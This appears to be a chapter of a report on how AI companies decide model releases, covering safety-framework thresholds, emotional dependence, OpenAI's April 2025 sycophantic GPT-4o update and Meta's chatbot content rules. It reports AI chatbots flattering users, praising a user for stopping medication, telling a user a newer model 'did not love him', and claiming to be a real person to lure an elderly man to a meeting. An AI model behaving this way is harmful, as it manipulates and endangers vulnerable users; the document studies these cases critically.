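Speakers of less-served languages may want something other than a role in release decisions. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries have worked on language technology. Speakers took part at every stage of one project, which produced tests of machine translation from English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use such work to improve their own products without supporting the community behind it.

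In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days. They then refused to share the data with companies, because they wanted Māori people to build and benefit from any technology that used it. A single vote on an American company's review body might give them less control than they already had over their data. A developer that wants their help may have to accept their terms or their refusal.

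People who never use a system can be the easiest to overlook. Partnership on AI gives the example of a customer who contacts a support service without realising that an AI is deciding whether to pass on the complaint or deny service. Anthropic's exercise would have missed some people like this, because the researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI after a pilot without the screening produced poor data. But the people this excluded are also unlikely to recognise when the technology has affected them.

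Giving users a seat can work against people who are affected by a model but don't use it. When an employer uses a model to rank CVs, the user is the employer, not the job applicant. A recruitment manager on the review body might ask for faster rankings, while an applicant would want an explanation and a way to challenge a mistake. Partnership on AI recommends consulting workers and labour organisations before deploying AI that automates work. For a recruitment tool, the developer could also consult applicants rejected by similar software, and ask a charity for unemployed people to help find them.

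## How the rules of review settle which harms count

Adding product managers or users to a review body may change little if its rules exclude the harms they know about. AI companies' safety frameworks define the harms that their risk reviews consider, and most everyday harm falls outside those definitions.

### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm differ widely. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 patients would count as severe under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

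The lower threshold is stricter in one respect, because the deaths must come from a single incident, which the Preparedness Framework does not require.

Other companies describe the harm in words. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" from models' high-impact capabilities. It relies on critical capability levels, the points at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Reviewers have more discretion in interpreting a word like "catastrophic" than a count of deaths, so the choice of reviewers matters more.

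The general approach is common in the industry. METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies and listed thresholds for severe risk among the policies' common elements.

In a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that its wider safety work covers many harms below the threshold. The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also left other risks to Google's general responsibility practices. The question is whether either company's wider work can stop a release.

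### Emotional dependence and the five criteria

OpenAI gives a risk its closest attention, as a "tracked category", if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a useful test of these criteria, as in the earlier example of the widower who talks to a companion app for five hours a day and stops seeing his friends.

The risk must be **plausible**, meaning that OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm. The widower could come to harm if, for instance, he stops taking his heart medicine and no friend is around to notice. Severe harm would require something similar to happen to thousands of people. With hundreds of millions of users, that is conceivable, so dependence probably meets this criterion.

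The harm must be **measurable**, meaning that there is a test of a capability that closely tracks it. Dependence meets this criterion only in part. OpenAI has a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, but it scores the model's replies. The widower's own circumstances and the app's voice and memory also affect whether he becomes dependent. Experts don't always agree on what a good reply is, and clinicians who rated replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

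**The harm must be severe.** Suicide would count as a grave injury, but losing touch with friends would not. OpenAI asks only for a plausible account of how the harm could reach the required scale, not proof that it has. A psychiatrist and a computer security expert might well disagree about whether such an account exists.

To count as **net new**, an outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost. People were already attached to games and simpler chatbots before then, but no product of 2021 could hold long, personal conversations with millions of people every day for almost nothing. Whether attachment counts as net new therefore depends on how a reviewer describes the outcome.

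The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that it is felt as soon as it occurs or that there is no feasible way to remedy it. Dependence clearly fails this criterion, because it develops over months and the company can retrain the model or add reminders to take a break, as OpenAI has done. Nobody can undo a suicide, but the company could act after the first few cases, long before there were thousands, whereas it could not recall a pathogen in the same way.

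This reasoning assumes that someone notices the first few cases and has the authority to act. A slow harm that nobody monitors can affect as many people as a sudden one.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and laws for showing where AI-generated content comes from.

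OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list in the same revision but made them a research category. Staff keep working on tests for research categories, and the SAG receives the results of periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend a change. Persuasion did not become a research category, so the framework gives staff no regular occasion to present new evidence about it to the SAG.

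Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework, meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative said the company had developed new tests that included studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of the framework still includes the category, as the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* shows.

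So two companies with similar products reached opposite decisions about much the same danger, which suggests that the criteria alone don't determine the decision. But neither company's definition would help the widower. Google's covers misuse, and nobody is misusing the companion app. When OpenAI returned to the subject in its governance framework, it wrote mainly about influence operations and election interference.

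### Rare harms among 800 million users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. To convert these estimates into numbers of people, the table uses the figure of 800 million weekly users from a blog post of the same month, *OpenAI Sharpens Its Safety Rules As Users Lean Emotionally On ChatGPT* (2025). The post gives the total as "more than" 800 million, so the results are slightly low.

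| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

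Adding the three groups together would count some people more than once, because the groups overlap. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 could do the same, since one person may show signs in many weeks.

These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the users counted were probably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have found help through it. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* is a fair headline in that respect, since it contains no claim about cause.

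The estimates also include some false positives, which OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a million show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others, or about 500 people. It would report about 1,400 cases, or 0.14%, and more than a third of them would be wrong, even though the detector classified almost everyone correctly.

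To learn whether the model causes harm, the company must compare similar people who used different versions. Suppose an update raises the share of users with signs of heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.18%, which is another 240,000 people across 800 million users. An A/B test with 100,000 people in each group would find about 150 cases with the old version and 180 with the new one. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the versions did not differ in this respect, so staff might reasonably dismiss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of evidence, they would need roughly 290,000 people in each group. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, but someone has to decide before the trial starts that it will look for this effect.

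Even a well-measured harm of this kind could fall outside the rules. Suppose a model contributes to one death a week for every 100,000 users who show signs of suicidal planning (an invented rate). Among 1.2 million such users, that would be 12 deaths a week and 624 a year, more than twelve times the governance framework's threshold of 50. But each death would be a separate incident, so no incident would come close to the threshold.

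Someone could argue that a faulty update is itself the single incident. OpenAI also writes that its definition "includes" risks above the threshold, which leaves room to consider risks below it. But a review body would have to choose to accept these arguments.

The same deaths would exceed 2,000 in the fourth year and could then count as severe under the Preparedness Framework. The risk would still fail the framework's last criterion because the company could have fixed the model in the meantime.

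### From a recorded test to a blocking one

A harm outside the safety framework can still affect a release if the company creates a blocking evaluation for it, a test whose failure stops the release. Staff first have to define the harm, build a test for it and run that test on every new model. The company then has to set a passing score in advance, decide that a model scoring below it can't ship, and give someone the authority to enforce that rule. Until then, the result is only recorded, and people can read it and release the model anyway.

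Safety reviews now partly cover emotional reliance. In October 2025 OpenAI added it to the standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide. The tests had previously covered only suicide and self-harm in this area. The change came several months after OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update without a specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the first results. A system card is a company's description of a model's tests and safeguards. On emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 out of 1, and the October version scored 0.976. On mental health, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

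The August scores show how much depends on having a test. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI believed that it avoided unhealthy emotional reliance better than GPT-4o, as the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most*. That may have been true, but after people had been using that version for weeks, the harder test showed that about half of its replies in difficult conversations still fell short.

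OpenAI's post doesn't set a minimum score for releasing a model. Choosing one would be difficult. OpenAI warns that the tests are new and may change, and it deliberately filled them with hard cases, so a score of 0.976 doesn't mean that 2.4% of ordinary conversations go wrong. The company also uses the same written guides to train the model and to judge its replies, so a high score shows that the model has learned the guides but doesn't necessarily show that fewer people become dependent.

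One alternative is to compare each model with its predecessor and delay the release if the new model is clearly worse. The comparison has to allow for chance variation in scores. For example, the October version's extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and OpenAI released it. If the test had 1,000 cases, a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

Blocking rules leave room for judgement too. If a model reaches the High level in a tracked category, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Reviewers have to judge whether the safeguards do so, because no test score determines it. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, find that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.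 Still, reviewers of a High model have to explain why its safeguards are sufficient, whereas nobody has a comparable duty to explain a poor score on emotional reliance.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since made any everyday harm grounds for blocking a release. Its *Safety* page lists system cards from October 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra and for updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. To answer the question, a system card would have to state a passing score and what happens to a model that misses it, as well as the model's scores.

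OpenAI's recent measures for everyday harm mostly apply to products that people already use. In October 2026 it announced limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, to be introduced over several weeks. Earlier that month, the nonprofit Common Sense Media had found that the teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. OpenAI also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, as Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reported. These reports may improve later models, but they can't stop a release that happens between them.

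The Model Spec, one of the places where OpenAI now deals with persuasion, does not seem to block releases either. When OpenAI updated it in October 2026, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, CNA reported. This is understandable, since those models came first, but it shows that OpenAI treats the document partly as a goal.

### Which harms companies study

Testing for a harm requires research on it first, and companies have published little about some everyday harms. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research.

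The companies' safety research focused increasingly on work before release, mainly alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues searched paper titles and abstracts for eight areas where deployed systems could do serious damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation and effects on behaviour. Only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' covered any of these areas. The percentages would be higher as shares of safety papers alone.

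After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for shared authorship, the companies had 24 papers on accuracy, nine on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behaviour. None of the behavioural papers, whether from companies or universities, dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with AI.

The method probably missed some relevant work. The behavioural search used words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", so it could overlook a paper on loneliness or emotional reliance. It did include "reward-hacking", which often has nothing to do with users. Companies also don't publish all their research. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

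Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present problems. The universities' figures make the commercial explanation less convincing on its own, because academics have no chatbot to protect and still wrote little about these subjects. Academics' lack of access to company data, which Strauss and colleagues also emphasise, may partly explain this.

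OpenAI's criteria can prolong the shortage of research. If nobody has studied how dependence develops, there is no good test for it, so it cannot be measured and stays out of the tracked categories. Staff then have less reason to study it.

### The defence of high thresholds

OpenAI defends its high threshold by saying it gives the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 revision as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most.

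This is a strong argument. If the SAG had to discuss tone, loneliness, refusals and wrong dates on benefit forms before each release, it might spend only ten minutes on a doubtful result about biological weapons. Since every model has some known problems, members could also get used to approving models despite them and treat a serious warning as routine.

The standard for severe harm would also be unworkable for everyday harm. It makes sense to refuse any significant chance of a pandemic. But when 800 million people use a product each week, some will be harmed whatever the company does, and withholding the product would harm others. Judging everyday harms means weighing them against the product's benefits, which requires different evidence and probably different people.

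However, this is a reason to write separate rules for everyday harm rather than to have none. An automated test of emotional reliance takes little of the SAG's time, and another body could deal with a model that fails it. Work on everyday harm may also help with the worst dangers. OpenAI has developed ways to recognise signs of self-harm or violence that emerge only over several conversations, and may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

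### Whether rules or members matter more

At a single release, the rules usually matter more than who the reviewers are. Suppose OpenAI had put a psychiatrist on the SAG in 2025 and left the framework unchanged. She could have warned about emotional reliance, and the chair could have replied that it was outside the group's remit. Now suppose OpenAI had kept the same members but required them to delay any model that was clearly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor. The biologists and security experts would have had to deal with the problem even if it didn't interest them.

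But people wrote those rules and can rewrite them. OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints the SAG, removed persuasion in a single revision. Fortune (2025) reported that specialists disagreed about the 2025 changes as a whole, with several praising the clearer risk categories and others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raising concerns. A different group of specialists might therefore have written a different framework.

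Members also have some discretion under the existing rules, for instance over threat models and doubtful cases. A psychiatrist could use the reviews of research categories to argue for adding emotional dependence. She would have the most room to argue that the harm is severe or net new, and the least to argue that it is instantaneous or irremediable.

Lawmakers can change the rules without joining any review body. OpenAI probably added manipulation back to its governance framework because it wrote the framework to comply with Californian and European law. The change was modest, since OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring after release to address manipulation, but it didn't require anyone on the SAG to change their mind.

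A product manager or user who cares about everyday harm may therefore achieve more by helping to write the rules than by attending a release meeting. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin reported in August 2026, is one such opportunity. If someone persuaded the company to add one sentence requiring staff to explain any clear rise in emotional reliance before a model ships, the requirement would apply to every later release, including those that person had no part in.

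## Two decisions whose participants are partly known

AI companies rarely say who argued for what before a launch, but two decisions are better documented than most. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company and several journalists have since described much of the review. That August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules and named the departments that had approved them. Some of the most important details in both cases come from unnamed employees.

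### How OpenAI checked the update

OpenAI published its account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. To update GPT-4o, engineers try many small changes to its training separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the resulting model. Before launch, that model goes through four kinds of check.

| Check | What staff look at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
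| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves when experienced model designers talk to it at length | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported, but no test for sycophancy |
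| A/B test | Ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. Among these, it used the tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but none of that work had become part of the checks.

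### How users' ratings changed the model

The update included changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and recent data. One changed reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer the model writes. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An invented example shows how this can produce flattery. A woman asks whether she should quit her job to sell candles. An honest answer, which includes a question about her savings, scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever the main signal's share is below two-thirds, even though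 nobody told the model to flatter her.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. The Wall Street Journal described the practice in a December 2025 report, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although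 some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. The Journal attributed this to unnamed people who worked on the model.

### The warning about HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

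According to this account, engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. When they tested these with users, a version called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

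That doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's account. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't record it as a test result. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk "for a while". Still, ignoring a team that had correctly identified the fault would be much harder to excuse than ignoring a vague feeling.

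OpenAI said it had to choose whether to withhold an update that had good evaluations and A/B test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert ...". It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one in which ChatGPT praised a user for speaking the truth after they reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

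### Who decided to launch it

OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. It mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is consistent with a launch review outside the company's procedure for severe harm.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update and is the most senior person Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect with it. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, and his expertise was in making technology people want to use. In early 2023, OpenAI had hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

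Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics "won out over vibes", but they don't say that Turley gave the final approval. The Decoder's summary of their article, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says that management approved the release, which is likely but goes further than the original.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Test users liked the update | OpenAI; unnamed employees |
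| Users came back more often | Four unnamed employees |
| Expert testers had doubts | OpenAI; an unnamed member of Model Behavior |
| The team discussed sycophancy as a problem | Three unnamed employees |
| Turley oversaw the update | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who also interviewed him |
| A particular person approved the launch | None of these accounts |

In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed who had authorised the release among the questions OpenAI had not yet answered. The answer may eventually come from a legal case. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight states sued the company in October over harm to young users, arguing that ChatGPT's agreeable design can reinforce dangerous beliefs (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). No court has yet found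 those allegations to be true.

Even without a name, the case is strong evidence against the claim that product staff are absent from releases in general. A product executive oversaw this update, and a measure that his team cared about counted in its favour. The case is much weaker evidence about the risk review of a new frontier model, and it is a single launch that the public heard about because it went wrong.

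The people who lost the argument also had the detailed product knowledge that is supposed to justify including product staff, since Model Behavior had spent years turning ChatGPT from a cautious robot into a warm companion. But they seem to have had only the third degree of representation, a chance to speak. The test users were present only as data, yet that data decided the outcome, so a group can evidently have great influence on a decision without being asked what it wants.

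### Why an average hides a rare harm

The April result is less surprising given what an A/B test measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives 100,000 people a new version of its assistant while another 100,000 keep the old one, and that 72% approve of the new version and 70% of the old. With groups this large, chance would usually move the difference by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

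Ten people using the new version are seriously harmed. One of them stops taking his antipsychotic medicine after the assistant praises his decision to stop, and he ends up in hospital. Nobody using the old version has a comparable experience. If all ten would otherwise have approved and now disapprove, the approval rate falls by 0.01 points, from 72% to 71.99%, and a slide that rounds to whole numbers still shows 72%. If the man was pleased with the praise and clicked thumbs-up before he became ill, his rating raises the approval rate.

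OpenAI said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. At that scale, the hypothetical gain would mean 10 million more satisfied users, and the hypothetical harm would mean 50,000 people in serious trouble. Someone has to decide whether the gain is worth the harm. Relying on the average is a bad way to decide, because it gives a slightly nicer email and a hospital stay equal weight.

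A smaller test might miss the harm. With 10,000 users, the company would expect one serious case and have about a 37% chance of seeing none. A one-week test could also end before the man became ill.

The company could count serious cases separately, for example by searching conversations for signs of crisis and asking clinicians to read a sample. OpenAI wasn't doing this in spring 2025. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Ten serious cases in its own A/B test would probably have gone unnoticed.

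### What OpenAI knew about its heaviest users

OpenAI had some evidence that enthusiastic use could be a bad sign. After it demonstrated a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the company's first study of users' emotional well-being. That autumn they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it every day for a month.

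The researchers were surprised to find that voice made no difference. People who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. But it is another reason to distrust whether users return each day as a measure of success.

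OpenAI and MIT published the findings in March 2025, a month before the HH launch. One idea from the study was to suggest that people take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after hearing how severely some users were affected.

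The objection to the study may have been reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it arguably needed less proof than a change that took more work. The researchers' hesitation also suggests that product staff had considerable informal power over safety features, whatever their role on review bodies.

### Whether users in person would have objected

A few ordinary users in the launch meeting might not have stopped HH. But if OpenAI had given twenty users the update for a weekend and asked them to find something wrong with it, several would probably have complained. The public noticed the flattery within hours of release. People could try deliberately absurd ideas and compare the replies with one another, whereas someone in an A/B test mostly reacts to one answer at a time.

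Users would have been less likely to notice the danger to people in a fragile state. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before. The users described a wonderful experience. An executive or a psychiatrist could recognise the strangeness of the emails as a warning, but the users who wrote them could not.

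The version that replaced HH is another reason for doubt. OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which staff called GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. GG had already been the default for about a month without an outcry like the one over HH, so a panel of users might well have rejected HH and accepted GG.

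Much of the serious harm also seems to have occurred outside the few days when HH was available. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish what caused each crisis, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people using ChatGPT for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer. Flattery obvious enough to joke about may do less damage than milder flattery that continues for months.

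### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking one. It said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even when an A/B test looked good. If that rule had applied in April, Model Behavior's doubts could have been enough to stop HH. But OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval, so the decision might have stayed with the same person.

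The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase "in some cases", in which interested users would try a model before launch and comment on it directly. This would let some users speak for themselves instead of being represented only by data. But people who volunteer to test early software are likely to be confident and curious, so their comments would be more useful for finding faults than for learning how the model affects someone in a crisis.

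It is unclear whether OpenAI carried out either promise. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Neither the Times reconstruction nor the Journal's report that December mentions an alpha test or a launch that OpenAI blocked because of a model's personality, but this is weak evidence because neither article was written to check the promises. OpenAI could resolve this by recording in its release notes who approved each model's behaviour and whether volunteers had tried the model.

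There is better evidence that the models themselves improved. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and the Journal reported that it also adjusted training to keep users' feedback from carrying too much weight. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, as the safety researchers had proposed.

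Commercial pressure had returned by October 2025, when Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that using such data had produced a "wow" rise in daily users.

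OpenAI says it balances users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That may be enough to prevent a repeat, because ratings are useful as long as something else limits their influence. But the Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it. Those employees weren't necessarily worried about safety, so their experience suggests only that staff who wanted more time could still be overruled eight months after HH.

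### Users who defended GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected to the new model's colder tone. One wrote to Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". OpenAI quickly restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. These users had no seat on a review body, but together they had enough influence to make the company reverse a decision it had already carried out.

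*Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit brought by the family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old user. According to the suit, Gordon had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. In transcripts included in the suit, he told GPT-4o that he was relieved to have it back, and it replied that GPT-5 did not love him as it did. He later killed himself. The family's claims are allegations, and nobody can know what he would have done if OpenAI had kept the model offline. But his relief seems to have been sincere, so if OpenAI had asked him that week, he would have said that bringing GPT-4o back was the right decision.

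OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. It said use had declined, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. That figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because the company had restored it only for subscribers. Officials had also said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which cites the Journal.

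The protests resumed. Fortune (2026) described a small group of users who begged Altman to keep the model, one of whom wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. A researcher at Syracuse University analysed posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. The people who wrote the other posts may have had more practical motives. OpenAI said that some subscribers had wanted GPT-4o restored in August because they needed time to move creative work to another model.

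Some of the protesters also believed the model had kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that getting rid of it was "evil". His experience matters even though other people had terrible ones. A California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over users who had died by suicide, attempted it, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. A support group had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

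The protests are therefore fairly strong evidence that users can defend a product that harms some of them, and sometimes one that is harming them personally. They don't show what most users wanted, because the protesters chose to take part. If OpenAI had filled users' seats with people from the campaign, they would probably have voted to keep GPT-4o. Bereaved families, who also have a claim to speak for users, would have voted against keeping it.

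OpenAI eventually separated some of what the protesters wanted from the model's risks by letting people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could help design this sort of compromise, as long as someone else checks whether the warmer settings also make the model more likely to agree with a delusion.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's case concerns a content policy, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which defined the replies that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The policy could affect many releases, but approving it was not a decision to release any particular chatbot.

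Reuters reported on the document in August 2025, and Global News also ran the article, as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Reuters did not list a product department, product managers, users or parents among the approvers.

The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They accepted romantic role play with a minor and remarks about how attractive a child was, including one addressed to an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. So the people who wrote the rules had considered the danger, but they still allowed conversations that most parents would find appalling.

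Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, which he said already prohibited sexualised content about children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not revise some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the new version.

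Several departments approved the document, which makes it hard to accept the explanation that these passages were a mistake. It is still possible, since the document ran to more than 200 pages and each department may have read mainly the parts it knew about. A lawyer could have checked for illegal content and assumed that the ethicist had considered what was suitable for children. That would mean a review by several professions can miss a problem that almost any parent would have noticed if shown the page.

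The case for including outsiders is stronger for this kind of harm than it was with HH. A parent would only need to read the example and have the authority to reject it. She would not need to use the chatbot for months or understand how Meta trained it.

The standards also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet, according to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76 and had periods of confusion years after a stroke, believed a Meta chatbot that told him it was real and invited him to its apartment. He fell on the way and died. Four months after his death, Reuters found that Meta's chatbots were still suggesting such meetings.

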